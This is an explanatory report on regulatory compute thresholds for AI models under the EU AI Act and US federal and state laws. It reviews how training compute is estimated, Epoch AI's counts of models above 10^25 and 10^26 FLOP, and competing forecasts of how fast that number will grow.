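# How many AI models exceed regulatory compute thresholds, and how fast the number grows

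## What compute thresholds are and which laws use them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law attaches duties to an AI model. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and three US states have adopted such thresholds to separate the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, from the far more numerous smaller ones. The EU threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations over a model's training. The US threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers need to know whether their models exceed a threshold, and regulators need to know roughly how many models they will have to oversee. That number keeps growing because developers make their biggest training runs several times bigger each year while the thresholds stay fixed.

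### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and considerably more in practice, because chips in a training cluster run well below their rated speed.

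For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

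Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. A model of the same size would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 4 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 41 trillion.

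Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed during training and the length of the run. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers both methods. Neither is exact. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and they argue that the details of the method hardly matter when growth is that fast. At that rate, compute increases tenfold, the difference between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months.

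### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper is the usual reference for the case in favour of compute thresholds, though it appeared after the drafters in Washington and Brussels had settled on their numbers. The paper argues that a regulator worried about large-scale harm would ideally measure how dangerous each model is, but testing is expensive and the results come late. Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate from its plans before the run begins, and that cloud providers can check without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods ends up with a weaker model.

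Compute has also tracked capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which more training compute lowers prediction error, and lower error has tended to bring better performance on useful tasks. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold generally exempts small firms and university groups. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. These estimates use a rental price they call optimistic and exclude salaries and earlier experiments.

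They acknowledge that compute is a rough measure of risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute every year. They conclude that a threshold should work only as a first filter. Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to test it, and the safeguards required should then depend on the test results. They think such a crude measure can justify light duties like notification, but generally not burdensome ones.

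Heim and Koessler recommended measuring only the compute used in pre-training, the initial large run, and ignoring post-training, the later work that turns a raw base model into a product. Both the EU act and the American state laws count post-training compute as well, which can affect how many models exceed the thresholds. Heim and Koessler noted that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and that the most they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Their figures predate the reasoning models of late 2024 and after, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers).

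### The European Union: a presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

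The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for counting a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions both above and below this threshold. For example, a chess engine or a weather model is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it, because it can do only one kind of task.

The 10^25 rule is a presumption that a developer can contest. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer can include arguments that the model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model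 met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and it must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority.

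The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself, with duties covering the modification, if its changes use more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in the model, so it is not a hard cutoff. If the original developer trains its own model further, it legally remains the same model however much compute is added, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines.

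### The United States: 10^26, first federal and then state

The American threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

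A week earlier, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule based on the same threshold. The rule's "controlled models" were those above 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) treats this as the main American threshold, which it was in April 2025. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

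Federal policy has since moved away from a fixed compute threshold. A newer executive order on frontier models contains no compute number and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Congress might still restore a threshold. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the state laws into federal law and bar the states from regulating separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews this plan alongside a bipartisan draft bill from the same week.

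The 10^26 threshold remains in state law for now. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier models by October, the date of the comparison in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their core definitions are nearly word for word the same. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because the definition covers both kinds of arithmetic, a developer cannot avoid it by switching number formats. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

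All three laws have a revenue test. A company of any size that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about the model when it releases it and report serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a full safety framework. The revenue test therefore affects how many companies have these additional duties, but not how many models exceed the compute threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the first version of New York's law defined large developers by compute instead, until an amendment adopted California's revenue figure.

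The California start date below comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the Illinois audit rule comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The other dates and details come from AGORA's copy of the California law, Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

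| Law | Signed | In effect | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Annual official review of the definitions |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours to report a safety incident, against California's 15 days |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Yearly independent audit of large developers |

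California's review is weaker than the Commission's power to change the EU threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler saw both as advantages of using compute.

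### What a count has to settle first

Counts of AI models above a compute threshold can differ even when they cover the same training runs, and much of the difference comes from how they treat tuned versions. A developer may release half a dozen models built on one base model, and a count of releases will then be several times higher than a count of base models. Epoch AI, the research group behind most public figures, counts base models, as it explains in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). EU law takes a similar approach to a developer's own versions. The state laws are harder to translate into a count, because they require a new public report for each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. They also count the compute used for tuning toward a model's total, so a base model that finished its first run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could later cross the threshold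 through reinforcement learning alone.

Unreleased models also make counting difficult, because outside researchers can count only the models they know about. The American state laws apply to a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but the duty to notify can begin before release. A model can also count as on the market without a public launch if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells. The regulators' lists could therefore be longer than any public catalogue.

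A worldwide count includes a Chinese model available only in China, but Kumar and Manning point out that neither EU nor US rules would apply to it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The EU rules depend on where a model is available, and the Commission counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market. A Chinese company that lets Europeans download its model is therefore covered even if it has no office in the EU. If another firm builds the model into a product for the EU market, the original developer keeps its duties unless it has explicitly excluded that market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

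## How many models have crossed the thresholds so far

The most detailed public count, compiled by Epoch AI, finds 33 AI models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP as of mid-2025, only one of them clearly above 10^26. The number is certainly higher now, but nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can say by how much, because the developers of the largest models rarely publish the details needed to estimate it.

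### Finding the candidates

Epoch AI first looks for models that might have reached 10^25 FLOP, then estimates their compute. It searches recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Epoch AI checked every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips for a training run of this size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers in its database more briefly. To catch large models from lesser-known labs, it also searched standard tests and leaderboards for models that matched or beat the lowest score among three early models known to be above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese models, it used two China-focused leaderboards and a slightly lower bar, the level of models known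 to fall just short of 10^25 FLOP.

This search favours good models. A developer that spent 10^25 FLOP badly and ended up with a mediocre model could escape notice.

Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with models whose training compute was known. Meta reported using slightly under 10^25 FLOP for its video generator, Movie Gen. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 beat Movie Gen in tests of user preference, and both companies had ample hardware, so Epoch AI added both models to its list. It added no image generators; the reference model, Stable Diffusion 3, used less than 10^23 FLOP, under a hundredth of the threshold. Epoch AI also looked at audio, biology and game-playing models and found none at this scale.

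Since the list counts base models, the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B have no separate entries. Epoch AI's 2025 report likewise counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. The rule is harder to apply when a developer doesn't disclose which base model it used. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have separate entries, although Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 probably started from a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the list counts one base model three times.

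### Estimating the compute

The best evidence is a figure from the developer, and it is rare. The clearest case on the list is Inflection-2, whose developer gave 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the announcement. (The list includes models at exactly 10^25, while the EU presumption applies only above it, so even this case is debatable in law.)

The next best estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which works when the developer discloses both numbers, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

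Without those numbers, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware and the length of the training run. Its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 comes from this method, as does its estimate of 3.0 × 10^25 for xAI's Grok-2, which also draws on statements from xAI and Elon Musk. Sometimes only the training cost is known. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided that cost by a cloud company's rental price and got 1.1 × 10^25. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which implies between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26, a range that covers almost the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

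Many well-known models offer nothing to go on except their test scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are all in this group. For these, Epoch AI works backwards from performance:

1. It collects scores on several benchmarks, both for the models in question and for models whose compute it knows.
2. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. To allow for better algorithms, it fits the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Including older, less efficient ones would make new models look bigger than they are.
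3. It reads off the compute that each of a model's scores implies, and takes the median across benchmarks.

To test the method, Epoch AI removed models of known compute from the data and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a very large model from a small one, but many models are close to the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. When Epoch AI removed the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate for a model that had used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was 2.0 × 10^25. Either error would have wrongly added a model to the count. If the estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro is too high by the average factor, the model used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP and should not be on the list.

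The method also fails for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores partly reflect extra computation done while answering. For these models, Epoch AI relies on judgement about what the developer could afford and which earlier model each was probably built on. For instance, it included GPT-4.1 because it judged the model better than GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by then.

That kind of inference can be wrong, because a newer, better model from a richer developer can still have a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that this happened with OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, probably because a larger effort would have taken more time and OpenAI was under strong market pressure. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024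 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### The 33 models

Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 entries high-precision (including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-2), 14 low-precision (including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) and ten speculative (including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Eight of the speculative entries have no compute estimate, only a judgement that the model probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. One of the high-precision entries, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI made its preliminary estimate.

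Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. Adding these to the best estimate of 33 gives 55 possible models in mid-2025, while counting only the high-precision entries gives nine.

These doubts affect the number of companies less than the number of models. Twelve developers made all 33 models, and three of them made 19: OpenAI with eight, Google with six and Anthropic with five. Four models come from Chinese developers.

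Only two entries have estimates above 10^26. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is at 4.6 × 10^26, with a high-precision label. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but this estimate is speculative. Epoch reasoned that Opus 4 is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost certainly needed a larger training run. Its probable range for Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. GPT-4.5 is at 6.4 × 10^25, with a low-precision label, and would cross the American threshold if that estimate were too low by a factor of 1.6.

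### The counts over time

GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The June 2025 figure in the table below comes from the same source, and Kumar and Manning cite the count for the end of 2024. For 10^23, the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models, the earlier figures come from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) and the latest from Epoch AI's May 2025 report.

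| Threshold | Date | Models | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2017 | 2 | Models known to exceed it |
| 10^23 | 2020 | 5 | Same |
| 10^23 | 2022 | 32 | Same |
| 10^23 | October 2024 | 127 | Same; another 94 likely exceed it |
| 10^23 | May 2025 | At least 324 | All models likely to exceed it |
| 10^25 | End of 2024 | 24 | Known and estimated |
| 10^25 | June 2025 | Over 30 | Publicly announced, known and estimated |
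| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33 | Same, from the detailed list |
| 10^26 | October 2024 | 0 | Models in the database |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 1 or 2 | Grok-3, and possibly Claude Opus 4 |

The number of models above 10^23 grew by about 47% in seven months, from 221 in October 2024 to 324, counting both confirmed and likely models. The October row in the table includes only the 127 models with confirmed compute and leaves out 94 unconfirmed ones, so comparing it directly with the later figure would give a misleading growth rate of 155%.

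Epoch AI's figures for the same year also differ from page to page. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, an earlier count, lists 11 models above 10^23 in 2020, while the later page lists five. The treatment of unconfirmed models may explain some of this. At 10^25, Epoch AI reports roughly two new models a month during 2024, or about 24 that year. That is slightly too many, because the total of 24 also includes models from 2023. These figures are good enough to show the pace, but differences of two or three models mean little.

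Counting only notable models, rather than all models, greatly reduces the total above 10^23 FLOP but should make little difference above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI considered only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP notable. However, a model can qualify as notable by costing more than a million dollars to develop, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions, so any publicly known model above the EU threshold should qualify.

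### Since mid-2025

On 24 November 2026, Epoch AI's page still gave the total as 33. The list has no entry for GPT-5, Grok 4 or anything later. Epoch AI's wider database held over 3,600 models in early October 2026, but its page gives no total for models above 10^25 or 10^26. Readers can download the database and count the rows above a threshold, but the count will leave out models without a compute estimate.

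Estimates exist for a few recent models. In September 2026, Epoch AI described the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is barely more compute than Grok-3 used. Whether Grok 4 counts as a separate model under the base-model rule depends on whether xAI trained it from scratch or built it on Grok-3.

The New York Times published a higher figure for a newer model in October. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian edition of the article, reports that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, more than 50 million times as many as for GPT-1 in 2018. This total is almost ten times the American threshold and almost a hundred times the European one. The article presents all its figures as estimates. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, by the technology writer Parekh (2026), says the figures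 are based on Epoch AI's work, so they are not an independent check on Epoch AI's methods.

OpenAI's disclosures about the hardware are consistent with a number of this size. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the training run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI training. If each chip sustained 10^15 FLOP per second, a plausible working speed for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 100,000 of them would take about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. Confirming the estimate would also require the actual length of the run.

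At least three models have a published estimate above 10^26 (Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra), or four if Claude Opus 4 is included. The true number is probably much higher, because most of the other leading models of the past year have no estimate. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) describes an Our World in Data chart of notable models that uses Epoch AI's numbers. Half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers could not produce even a rough figure, and the missing ones are mostly frontier models. On a separate timeline of leading models, almost every one from the past year lacks an estimate, and none has a figure reported by its developer.

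Compute figures were also missing for many earlier models. According to Epoch AI's 2025 report, 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 had one. But missing figures for the largest models distort a count at 10^25 or 10^26 the most, because those are the models being counted.

Existing estimates can also be off by a factor of 30 or more, as Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) warn in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for Our World in Data. This is the worst case. In its database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" if within 10 and "Speculative" if within 30. Even "Likely" estimates are too imprecise to sort models by threshold. A "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 could mean a true value anywhere from 3 × 10^24, below both the systemic-risk threshold and the American one, to 3 × 10^26, above both.

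Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Each of those runs takes 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the same computing power would be enough for almost five runs a month at 10^26. Companies use much of this capacity for experiments and for serving customers, so the number of possible runs does not show how many models exist. It does mean that a run of 10^25 FLOP, which took OpenAI three months for GPT-4, is now a minor job for any of the largest developers, and that a shortage of chips no longer keeps their models below either threshold.

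## Forecasts of how many models will cross the thresholds

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. These are cumulative totals of models trained above the threshold, not annual releases.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI builds each future year's models in four steps:

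1. It projects the compute of the largest training run, by multiplying the money spent on the hardware by the computing speed each dollar buys, and then by the length of the run.
2. It spreads the other models out below the largest run, using the pattern of notable models from 2010 to 2024. Most of them used a small fraction of the compute of the largest run of their time.
3. It reshapes the top of that spread to fit a separate projection of how many models will be near the frontier, meaning above 10% of the largest run so far.
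4. It draws as many models from the spread as it expects developers to publish that year, and counts those above each threshold.

Readers can check the first step by hand. Epoch AI starts from about $3 billion of hardware at the beginning of 2025. At roughly $35,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, including its share of servers and networking, that buys about 86,000 chips. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 100 days, the run uses about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, fairly close to the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

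A model trained with 1% of that compute is far below both legal thresholds, but once the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP, a model trained with 1% of its compute is at the American threshold. The count therefore rises quickly even if the number of models near the frontier hardly changes.

Epoch AI ran the projection for three scenarios. The first three columns of figures are inputs for 2030, and the last is the resulting total.

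| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run | Notable models a year | Models near the frontier | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but disappointing progress stops them from building bigger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many more companies train models near the frontier.

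Epoch AI's first drafts had investment of about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. It lowered both figures after checking how much electricity all the projected training would need. With the lower figures, training in 2030 would need about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario and around 700 gigawatts in the aggressive one. Most forecasts for all AI data centres that year centre on about 100 gigawatts, and Epoch AI calls the 700 gigawatts plausible but unlikely.

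The median scenario is inconsistent. Epoch AI describes it as continuing the historical trend, with investment roughly tripling each year and the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold. But investment needs to grow only about 2.3-fold a year to go from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Combined with the projected gains in hardware and run length, that would increase compute about 3.4-fold a year. The slower growth in investment is easier to defend, since Epoch AI found in a separate dataset that the cost of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year.

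The median forecast is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026, 30 a year later and 80 at the start of 2028. For the start of 2027, the forecasts already range from about 10 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would delay this growth by about a year, and the number of models above it would still pass 100 by 2030.

Epoch AI varied each input between a low and a high value while holding the others fixed, to see which ones matter most. In the first years, the number of models near the frontier makes the biggest difference, because only those models can reach 10^26 FLOP. By 2030 it hardly matters, because a run of 10^26 FLOP is average by then. The total number of models and the shape of the spread matter throughout. Replacing the 2010 spread with the 2017 one can change the count by up to a factor of two. Investment matters less,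 and hardware efficiency and run length matter very little.

Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of four high thresholds, and missed by 5 models on average. Using only data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. That is respectable for a forecast based on data from before GPT-3, but an error of 5 is large compared with the 10 models projected to exceed 10^26 by the start of 2026. The test covered only part of the method, because Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment, hardware and run length.

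### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute used for AI each year, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold annually, and assign around 40% of it to training. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The largest model's share of training compute has varied from year to year, so they draw it at random in each run of the simulation.

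The paper's example for 2023 shows how to get from a year's training compute to a number of models. The three smallest size classes received about 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the compute, leaving almost 99% for larger models. (The paper's table prints these shares as fractions with a percent sign attached, so they look a hundred times too small.) Each step up in size thus brings roughly ten times as much compute. If each model also uses ten times as much, the number of models stays about the same. For example, 10^23 FLOP is enough for ten models of 10^22 FLOP each, and 10^24 FLOP is enough for ten models of 10^23 FLOP each.

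For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the median forecast starts from 23 models at the end of 2024:

| End of year | Total above 10^25 | Added during the year | Total relative to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 1.96 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 1.71 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 1.52 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 1.41 |

The 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306. At 10^26, the medians follow almost the same path two years later, reaching 24 models at the end of 2026, 47 at the end of 2027 and 81 at the end of 2028 (90% interval: 45 to 148).

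The number of models added rises every year, while the growth rate falls from 96% to 41%. Both follow from the way the budget works. Growth of 4.1 times a year makes models of every rank about 0.6 orders of magnitude larger, so each year another slice of the size range moves above the fixed threshold. If every order of magnitude holds a similar number of models, the number added rises by a similar amount each year. In the table it rises by 8 to 10 models a year, which implies about 13 to 16 models per order of magnitude. The growth rate falls because the models added each year are a shrinking fraction of those already counted. The number added is probably the more useful figure for a regulator, because it determines how many new models need attention in a year.

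Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023. The pattern they used to divide up the compute came partly from those same years, so this was an easier test than predicting years whose data they hadn't used.

### Why the two forecasts differ

Kumar and Manning forecast that 24 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, close to Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 by the start of 2027. The forecasts differ more a year later, when Kumar and Manning expect 47 models (23 more) and Epoch AI expects 80 (about 50 more).

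Different assumptions about growth in compute don't explain this. Kumar and Manning assume growth of 4.1 times a year, which is between the 4.6 that Epoch AI states for the largest run and the 3.4 that its investment figures imply.

The more likely explanation is how each method sets the number of models. Kumar and Manning divide a fixed amount of training compute among models, so every large model leaves less for the others. Epoch AI sets the number of models separately, with 18% annual growth in the median scenario, and then adds up their compute to check that the total is feasible. The distribution of compute across models probably matters too. Epoch AI's models cluster well below the largest run, so once the frontier has moved far enough, the whole cluster passes 10^26 within a few years. Kumar and Manning's models are spread more evenly across sizes, so they cross at a steadier pace.

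It is hard to say which approach is more realistic. Compute is limited, which favours a budget, but a budget requires knowing what share of the world's AI compute goes into training runs, and the evidence on that is poor. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. If other developers are similar, 40% is too high a share for the final runs that produce the models being counted.

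### The forecasts against the record

The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the 33 that Epoch AI counted in mid-2025. This is the only usable comparison at that threshold, but it covers only six months, and ten of Epoch AI's 33 entries are speculative.

Forecasts for the 10^26 FLOP threshold look much too high. Epoch AI's median forecast was about 10 models by the start of 2026, but at most three had a published compute estimate above the threshold by then. By late 2026 the count was three or four, while forecasts for the end of the year were 24 and about 30.

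Missing data explains some of this gap, since most leading models of the past year have no compute estimate. Kumar and Manning's median forecast would be right if about twenty base models above 10^26 FLOP had gone unrecorded.

There are also signs of a real shortfall. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes in a footnote that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. So many of the best models in 2025 were probably under the American threshold, and better data would not have added them to the count.

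The same seems to be true of at least one developer in 2026. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had earlier guessed from Anthropic's overall compute supply that Mythos used about 10^27 FLOP.

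The largest known training runs are also smaller than Epoch AI's median scenario implies. Growth of 3.4 times a year from 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025 would have taken the largest run past 2 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. The highest published estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is just under 10^27 FLOP. A larger run may exist without a public estimate, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a developer's own statement.

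Both forecasts for 10^26 were probably too high for 2026, though by less than the public count suggests. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, with about 10 models by the start of 2027, looks closest, but its assumption about investment looks wrong. It has investment levelling off at $30 billion for the largest cluster, and the largest known AI data centre already has capital costs of about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, although that figure may include buildings and power equipment that the scenario leaves out. Developers kept buying chips, but many of their best models came from smaller training runs than the forecasters expected.

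### Weak points the forecasts share

Both forecasts assume that developers will keep enlarging their training runs. GPT-5 was the first prominent exception. It would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but OpenAI used less pre-training compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning techniques that made post-training much more productive. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. It expected the reduction to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It also predicted that GPT-6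 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra supports that prediction.

Growth could still be slower than either forecast assumes. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers can't lengthen runs indefinitely, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is released. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, well below Kumar and Manning's 4.1. Sales measure only additions to the chips in use, but the total can't keep growing much faster than the additions. The largest developers may still grow faster by taking a bigger share of the supply. Anthropic's spending on compute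 is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

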